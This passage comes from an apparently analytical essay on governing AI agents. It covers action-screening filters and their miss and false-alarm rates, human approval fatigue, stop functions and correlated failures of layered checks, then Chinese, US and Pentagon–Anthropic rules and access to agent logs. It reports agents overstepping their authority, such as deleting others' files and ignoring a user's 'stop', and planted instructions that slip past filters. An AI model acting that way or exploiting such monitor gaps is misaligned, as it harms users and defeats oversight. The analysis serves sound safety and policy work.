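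The regulator can test the model instead, but this gives only statistical assurance. If a model breaks a limit in none of n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A model that passes all of 300 tests could therefore still fail 1% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use and be repeated for each new version of the model.

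Trained limits can fail without any attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless requests that they could complete without exceeding their authority. In one example, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file, and each of the four left a different set of files alone. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In every run of the main tests with one DeepSeek model, the fact that made an action harmful appeared before the agent had to confirm the action. The agent still confirmed it in 39% to 87% of those runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

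### Filters that screen an agent's actions

A *classifier* is a model that sorts its input into categories, here usually "allow" and "block". It can screen what an agent reads, writes or is about to do. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Reducing one usually increases the other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with two such filters. The first screens tool results, such as web pages, and adds a warning if it finds a likely planted instruction. The second checks planned actions in place of a person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or tool results, which may contain planted text.

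The action filter works in two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flagged. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
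| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The test included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

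Later results were better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the filter blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in one experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the filter on artificial attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

An independent test had much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's filter approved 54% of the actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the filters could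 tell the two kinds of action apart.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the tests used different kinds of harmful action. Anthropic's experiment used obviously dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that wasn't stated in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it chose some that belonged to someone else. The filter approved the deletion, but blocked it when the request specified only the user's own files.

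Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to every request and had the filters judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the filters don't always give the same answer twice.)

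The agents also improved greatly when they repeated the tasks with one extra sentence stating the limits. They proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, although by the 3/n calculation the true rate could still be close to 1%.

Using a stronger model as the filter didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

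The filters need little extra computation. Anthropic's slower stage handles less than a tenth of harmless calls, and Anthropic says the whole check uses few extra tokens, the units of text that models process. Blocking legitimate work is usually a bigger drawback than the added computation.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise:

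- 95% of 100, or 95 real alarms;
- 1% of 999,900, or 9,999 false alarms.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, f matters far more than c. A perfect filter for harmful actions with the same false alarm rate would add only five real alarms to the 95. The table gives the results for other filters, using the error rates that Anthropic measured on real actions:

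| Filter | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter in the example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's first stage | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's two stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2.0% |
| The filter in the example, on irreversible actions only | 95 | 79 | 55% |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public service appeared irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million. It also assumes, optimistically, that all 100 harmful actions are among them. Still, narrowing what a filter checks can help much more than making it slightly more accurate.

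This matters for any duty to detect and block misconduct, such as the one outlined in China's Implementation Opinions, which set no threshold. A company that automatically blocks every flagged action in the example will stop 9,999 legitimate actions and 95 harmful ones, while five harmful ones will still get through. Blocking legitimate actions may be tolerable for a coding agent, which can usually find another way to do the job, but it would be much worse for an agent that orders urgent medicines.

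If the company has people check each alarm first, at two minutes each, the checking will take 336 hours. The reviewers will see about 105 false alarms for every real one and will probably start dismissing them.

No filter can catch every harmful action, so none could satisfy a law that punished every miss. If the law considered only how many harmful actions were caught, it would reward companies for blocking almost everything. A regulator could instead require companies to report both miss rates and false alarm rates, measured on realistic tasks. The regulator would also need to estimate how common harmful actions are, which is hard because undetected ones aren't counted.

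### Asking a person

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, potentially harmful and hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how people will oversee payments, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents can freely edit files in the user's work folders. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they might otherwise change their own permissions.

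Some companies give agents more independence as they build a good record. One proposed threshold is that humans approve about 95% of an agent's requests without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces this figure to a single practitioner's article, which has no measurements to support it. The threshold looks too low, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of all permission requests. The article's proposal sensibly always requires human approval for irreversible actions.

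**What the person must see.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and separating what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they decide on approval requests. For the licence payment, a useful request would give the amount and the full account number. It would also state that the account differs from the one on file, that the number came from an email received that morning, and that the bank may be unable to recover the money.

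Most permission requests are probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This weakening of attention is called *approval fatigue*.

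Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own filter, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. But other researchers also found that people miss many problems. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent sometimes introduced an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

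A visible failure made the participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is weak evidence.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that lasted about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants used one of three approval systems:

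| System | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows routine actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | About 40% | 10.9 |

The model in the second system referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so the failures there occurred when participants approved them. In the third system, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants may have wanted some of the unrequested actions. For instance, in the system that required approval for every action, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

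The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) objects that such rules describe what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. It also revives Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared to take over when it fails. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, but doesn't test these remedies.

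People do better in other forms of oversight. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested manipulative website designs, human supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but the supervisors often ended tasks early when the agent did something unexpected. One careful review of a plan would therefore probably protect a firm better than fifty requests to approve single commands, provided that something else checks that the agent keeps to the plan.

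### Stopping an agent safely

Experienced users rely less on approving each step and more on stepping in when something goes wrong, which requires a working stop function. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

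Typing "stop" may not be enough, because the model receives the word as more text. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A reliable stop function must work outside the model, by refusing further tool calls and cancelling the agent's credentials. It must also reach every agent that received part of the task. In the licence example, stopping the purchasing agent at 09:00:12 would not have stopped the payment agent, which requested the transfer a second later.

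A stop can also do damage if it comes halfway through a task:

| Interrupted task | Possible harm | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The bank has sent the money but the firm's records show the invoice as unpaid, so another agent pays it again | Give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can reject a duplicate |
| Replacing firewall rules | The agent has deleted the old rules but not yet added the new ones | Prepare all the new rules first, then switch in one step |
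| Moving customer records | Some records are missing from both systems | Copy and check everything before deleting the originals |
| Adjusting a patient's insulin | The pump continues with a dose that is no longer right | Switch to a preset safe mode and alert a nurse |

The AI Act accounts for this by calling for a stop function that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. Older engineering fields have a similar idea. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard under which engineers define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, detect when it has left them, and trigger a safe fallback. For an office agent, the fallback might be to finish or reverse the current step, start nothing new, and give a person a list of what remains undone.

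Automatic stops need the same care. Claude Code pauses and asks the user for help after its filter blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process instead, whatever stage the task has reached.

A firm can avoid many half-finished tasks by having the agent work on a copy. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's changes in a copied workspace until a person approves them all at once. If someone stops the agent before then, the firm can discard the copy. In 50 scripted programming tasks with 1,500 tool calls, the system required 50 approvals, about 94% fewer than the comparison. This works well for files, but not for actions such as bank transfers or emails to customers, which can't be tried on a copy.

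### Layers that fail together

Since every one of these checks makes mistakes, most developers use several. Combining checks can greatly reduce either misses or false alarms if the checks fail independently. Suppose the company in the million-action example uses two filters, each with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If it blocks an action when either filter flags it, it misses only 0.25% of the harmful actions (5% × 5%) but has nearly 20,000 false alarms. If it blocks an action only when both filters flag it, it catches about 90 of the 100 harmful actions with only about 100 false alarms.

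In practice, checks often fail on the same cases. The probability that a filter and a person both miss a harmful action is

P(filter misses) × P(person misses, given that the filter missed)

and the second probability can be higher than the person's usual miss rate. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers illustrates this, since Anthropic also ran its filter on the same commands. From the published totals, the results were:

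| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Filter allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the filter missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding a person to the filter would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If the two checks had been independent, the number would have fallen to about 100.

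Checks can also share a model, as in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code, where the same model proposed and judged the actions. A blind spot in one role could easily recur in the other. Having one check may also make people less careful about the next. In Yan's study, people who had set their own rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who decided on everything. The rules may have given the first group a false sense of security, but the study wasn't designed to establish the cause.

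The most serious weakness the three controls share is missing information. In the licence example, the model can miss the planted instruction and mistake the new account for a genuine update, the action filter can approve the €4,800 payment because it is within the limit, and a manager can approve it because the supplier's name is familiar. A fourth check using the same information would probably fail too, so having the policy engine compare the account with the one on file adds more protection than another filter would.

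## Who decides what agents must not do

A rule that lets the purchasing agent pay only the account on file is easy to defend. It covers one kind of action and protects the firm from theft. The firm wrote the rule and can change it, and an employee whose legitimate payment is blocked can ask the finance department to review it.

The firm's policy engine would enforce a ban on buying foreign newspapers just as well. It would check the supplier against a list, refuse the purchase within milliseconds and log an ordinary failed check. A government that requires guardrails and defines misconduct loosely can therefore restrict much more than dangerous behaviour.

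Four questions help to judge how open a rule is to that kind of use:

1. **How precisely does it define the conduct?** Companies that can't tell where a line runs tend to stay well behind it, so a vague rule forbids more in practice than on paper.
2. **Does it concern harm or opinion?** An investigator can document stolen money, injuries and leaked data. Whether a text promotes the wrong values depends on who is reading it.
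3. **Who can change it?** A rule that one office can rewrite overnight is easier to abuse than one that needs a vote in a legislature.
4. **Can anyone appeal?** Somebody independent has to hear the appeal, and the person affected has to know that a rule stopped the action.

### Values, media and public opinion in the Chinese texts

Point 5 of China's Implementation Opinions calls for agents' behaviour to comply with laws, regulations and "mainstream societal values", in the translation by Geopolitechs. Since the sentence lists values separately from laws, the values presumably rule out some conduct that is legal. The Opinions don't define these values. They also warn against agents that spread "harmful values", again without an example.

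The judges might be the "professional institutions" whose content resources and review mechanisms point 5 proposes to use. It doesn't name them, but state media would fit the description, since People's Daily Online has sold content review to other platforms for years.

No policy engine can check for values this vague, but Chinese regulators found a workable answer to the same problem with chatbots. Their 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The rules ban content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. In 2024 the standards committee that later wrote Framework 3.0 published a technical document that turned this into numbers:

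- a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords;
- at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%;
- at least 500 test questions that it should answer, of which it may refuse at most 5%.

The last requirement shows that the drafters understood overblocking, because without it a company could pass by refusing every sensitive question. The document sets out categories of risk, but companies choose most of the keywords and questions themselves. A company that guesses too narrowly risks its licence to operate, which is worse than refusing a few questions it could have answered because it guessed too broadly.

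For agents, the equivalent would be a list of forbidden actions, such as opening certain websites or paying certain organisations. The Opinions contain no such list, but point 5 covers agents' *behaviour*, so it could support one. A chatbot that refuses a question about a labour protest withholds some information, while an agent that refuses to book a room for the protesters' meeting or send their petition interferes with the activity itself. The organisers could still do both themselves, though that will become less practical if businesses start designing their services mainly for agents.

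Point 3, in Sinocism's translation, includes media among its four sectors for mandatory standards. In the other three (healthcare, transport and public security), a faulty agent could easily get someone killed. The danger in media is harder to compare with that, and the authorities most likely included it because they regard control of information as a security matter in its own right. A media standard could still be fairly harmless, for example if it dealt with faked video. But if the authorities ever make the values requirement binding on agents, media would be a natural place to start.

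Point 28 gives agents a role in content control. It encourages publishers and platforms to develop agents for analysing users, planning topics, recommending content, moderating posts, providing emotional counselling and carrying out "public opinion guidance", the Communist Party's usual term for steering public discussion.

This is in tension with point 5, which warns against agents that exploit their data advantages to spread harmful values. An agent that studies its users and then chooses what they read could be doing what point 5 warns against or what point 28 recommends, depending on which values it spreads.

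### How content rules already reach agents

Some rules already apply to companies offering agents in China. According to a survey of Chinese AI regulation by Han Kun Law Offices (2026), rules in force since 2022 and 2023 require services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to file their algorithms with the authorities. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require these services to undergo a security assessment.

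The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. China's filing requirement applies to systems that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It would probably cover an agent that writes and posts on its owner's social media accounts, but probably not the purchasing agent, even though that agent can lose €4,800 in a few seconds.

Enforcement increased sharply in 2026. In April the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported in July that, in the first phase, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of content. A similar campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 products by June 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The fourfold increase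 may partly reflect growth in the number of AI products.

The first phase targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels on AI-generated material and models that companies had failed to register. By early September, a second phase had removed another 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published examples included platforms hosting agents whose pictures, profiles or conversations were sexually explicit or otherwise harmful to minors.

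Much of this would be uncontroversial in Europe, where regulators also target faked voices and sexual content aimed at children. Other targets were closer to opinion, such as the "digital swill" covered by the campaign's launch announcement in Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), meaning low-grade AI material with muddled logic, harmful values or "distorted cultural narratives". *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June the regulator penalised accounts for AI-made military falsehoods that, in its view, misled the public and damaged the military's image. Misleading the public is a harm, at least if the stories were false, but a true story can also damage an army's image.

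The regulator didn't break down the 14,000 products by type or offence, so it is unclear how many were agents or how many penalties were politically motivated. In response, MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu built a review model for conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through, which could catch either a fraudster or someone approaching a banned subject indirectly. Once a company has built such a system, it can add a political subject without new engineering.

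Appeals are complicated because the regulator has two names, one as a government agency and one as an office of the Communist Party, and it announced the campaign under the Party name. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies over their decisions, but not Party bodies. A company could contest a formal fine, since that would normally come from the government side. A user whose agent quietly declines a task has no official decision to contest, because the company made the choice in advance.

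### How much of this is about safety?

Officials also had ordinary safety reasons for regulating agents. When reporters asked about the background to the Opinions, the official from the Cyberspace Administration cited privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control over agents' behaviour. Several of the Opinions' provisions directly address these risks, including users' final say over an agent's decisions.

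Framework 3.0, by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, goes further and warns in its preface that models may be starting to improve themselves at a speed and in a direction that people can't foresee or control. It also describes agents that break into other systems while pursuing a legitimate task, without being asked to attack anything. One of its five principles is that AI should always remain under human control. It would be strange to write all this merely as cover for censorship, particularly in a document that companies are free to ignore.

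Even the technical parts deal with content control, though. The entry on injection attacks describes the risk that malicious instructions could get a model past its guardrails to output illegal information, which in China includes political material.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) is the most careful attempt to weigh the two motives. Sheehan and Singer studied the previous version of the framework, from September 2025, and concluded that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs had been secondary. They didn't expect these priorities to change, but they saw the new material on open-source models, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as a serious attempt to prepare for large risks.

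Sheehan and Singer also point out that the two motives can be the same, because AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. A government that wants to stay in charge therefore has a sincere interest in shutdown switches and activity logs, even if nobody in Beijing cares about safety for its own sake.

Their ranking still mostly fits what has happened since. The content rules are binding and officials enforce them in thousands of cases, while the advice on runaway agents remains voluntary. The one exception is the industry ministry's binding November notice on devices with built-in agents, whose reported conditions concern matters such as fraud, not values. This suggests that binding safety rules for agents are now developing alongside the content rules, though several years later.

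### The US order on "woke AI"

The United States has set conditions on the opinions of AI models too, but as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
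- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order cites a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. A government department has good reason not to buy such a product, and the first principle would be enough to reject it. The second principle is more political because it names a single dogma, which the President's opponents are more likely to support. The order's examples include unconscious bias and systemic racism, concepts that scholars study and debate. Officials could disagree about whether a model that summarised this research fairly was neutral or dogmatic.

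The order has limits that China's rules lack. It applies only to models that the federal government buys, and it says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A model may express a partisan judgement if the user asks for one. Vendors can comply largely by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that required agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

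If a vendor doesn't fix a violation, an agency can end the contract and the vendor then has to pay for removing the model, which gives vendors a strong reason to be cautious. A company that trains one model for all its customers may also find it cheapest to adjust the model for everybody, in which case the order would affect people who have never dealt with the government. As with China's keyword lists, outsiders would have trouble telling how much of a model's caution the rule required and how much the company added for fear of breaking it.

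### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In their 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon many uses that it forbids other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two.

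On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would label it a supply chain risk if it refused. He also mentioned a law that might let the government compel the company to provide its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

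The restrictions were contract terms, not guardrails in the technical sense, though both sides called them guardrails at times. Anthropic couldn't enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitoring software couldn't block anything. The Pentagon could have broken either restriction without Anthropic finding out. The terms still had some force, since officials generally prefer not to breach a contract, but their value as limits depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's good faith.

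The Pentagon's main argument is that a vendor should not decide how the department uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can rewrite a company's terms of use. There is also a small precedent for the worry that a vendor's restrictions could interfere with government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

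Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. That may well be right, but a company has no special authority to judge whether the law is adequate. It is free to decline a sale, as any seller is, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

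The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, but that the wider measures violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process. The government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

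On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. The judges found, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's holding that Hegseth hadn't exceeded his authority under that law or the Constitution.

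The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude therefore still stood in late November, despite the California ruling. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Law360). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

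The phrase "all lawful uses" is less neutral than it looks. It adds no restrictions of its own, so the only limits are those in existing law. It therefore permits uses that are lawful mainly because Congress hasn't considered them yet. The government using the agent also interprets that law, often in secret where surveillance and warfare are concerned.

### Three provisions under the test

The table applies the four questions to one provision from each dispute.

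| Question | China: agents must follow "mainstream societal values" | US order: models must not favour "ideological dogmas" | Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is it? | Very imprecise: no definition and no examples | Imprecise: one named dogma and no threshold | Fairly precise: two uses, though people could dispute the edges of both |
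| Harm or opinion? | Mostly opinion | Opinion; the separate truth-seeking principle concerns accuracy | Harm: wrongful deaths and loss of privacy |
| Who can change it? | Three authorities, without a legislature; officials can also reinterpret it without changing the text | The President alone | The company, in its terms; once signed, both parties to the contract |
| Can anyone appeal? | A company can contest a formal penalty, but a user has almost nothing to contest | A vendor can contest the loss of a contract | No, but a customer can negotiate or buy elsewhere |

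China's provision does worst, mainly because of its reach. The Opinions aren't enforceable by themselves, but if regulators turn point 5 into a binding rule, it will apply to every agent on the Chinese market, so users who dislike it won't be able to switch to a product without it. An American who finds the government's chosen model too timid can use a different one at home.

Anthropic's restrictions do well on the first two questions and badly on the other two, which is roughly what the Pentagon complained about. Being able to buy from another vendor can make up for the lack of an appeal, but only while other vendors offer different terms. This worked for the Pentagon, which had several vendors to choose from, but it would work much less well for a small firm if the three or four companies with the best models all adopted the same restriction.

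The test measures how easily someone could misuse a rule, not whether anyone has. Some useful rules are vague because nobody has found better words. Companies will argue for years over what the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation covers, for example. That ban is still less worrying than the values requirement, because a regulator has to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and a court can overrule the regulator. An independent appeal is almost the only protection against misuse of a rule that is both vague and about opinion.

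To appeal, the user also needs to know what happened. When an agent declines to book a room or buy a newspaper, it may report only that the task failed, and the user will probably blame the software. The rule-check entry in the agent's log could prevent this with fairly little effort if it recorded who imposed the rule (the user, the firm, the model's developer or the state) and the agent had to tell the user.

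## Who can read the records

A log entry that shows a user why an agent declined a task also shows everyone else with access to the log what the user wanted. Agents' logs reveal more than most records companies already hold, because they combine a person's requests, documents, purchases and contacts in one sequence.

Suppose someone asks a personal agent to find a specialist for a health problem and book an appointment that their employer won't notice. Phone records would show a call to a clinic, the browser history would show a few pages about an illness, and the bank statement would show a payment. To learn what happened, someone would have to collect all three and guess the rest. The agent's log would contain the request in the person's own words, the test results the agent read, the gaps in the work calendar, the messages to the clinic and the payment, all under one trace number. It might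 also contain the model's written reasoning, including unchecked guesses about the person's health.

The links that let an investigator trace the stolen licence fee back to an email could just as easily help someone find a journalist's source. The log also exposes people who never used the purchasing agent, because it stores the full text of every email the agent opens.

### Who can demand a log

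| Reader | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | Needs consent or another legal ground | Needs a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Mostly its own terms of service and state privacy laws |
| Employer | May process what staff management requires, under lawful workplace rules | GDPR and national labour law; normally has to warn staff first | Largely free to monitor its own systems; some states require notice |
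| Regulator | Companies must cooperate with inspections | Data protection authorities can demand access now; AI Act authorities can request high-risk systems' logs once those duties apply | Sector rules, such as those for broker-dealers |
| Police | Companies must give technical support and assistance | National law, plus cross-border orders since August 2026 | Warrant or subpoena, depending on the data and the company |
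| Security service | Duty to assist; the service approves its own requests | National law, with EU limits on what companies must do | Orders from a special court; letters for limited data without a judge |
| Opponent in a lawsuit | Can ask the court to collect evidence | Varies by country, usually narrow | Can demand anything relevant and proportionate |

**China.** The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security bodies protect national security and investigate crime. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires the police and state security bodies to follow "strict" approval procedures when they collect data, and requires companies to cooperate. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, the head of a city-level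 state security office can give that approval.

These laws do contain limits, such as the National Intelligence Law's requirement that the services respect people's rights. But a company that considers a request excessive has no practical way to ask an independent judge to review it before complying, and the duty of secrecy may prevent the company from telling the user. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that 31 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, had signed a voluntary pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. The pact may restrain the companies themselves, but it can't override their legal duty to assist the state.

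Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order an online service in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve an order for the content of communications, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services that let users communicate or store data for them. It probably covers an agent with a saved history, though the agent's makers could dispute that.

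The law limits what employers can read, even on computers they own. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of its monitoring.

In practice, American police need a warrant to get stored emails from an email provider. That protection comes partly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and it is unclear whether a company that runs an AI agent counts as a provider under the Act. If it doesn't, the police might try a subpoena, which usually needs no judge. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a week of a phone's location records, even though a company holds them, because the records reveal so much. That argument should be at least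 as strong for an agent's log, though this is a prediction.

### The ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case

American civil lawsuits may be the easiest way to obtain other people's logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles in ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted users' conversations, which OpenAI had stored to run its service, as evidence of how often ChatGPT copied their articles.

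The court dealt separately with keeping logs and handing them over, and the two disputes concerned different data.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to the order, OpenAI had already objected that many countries' privacy laws provide for deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

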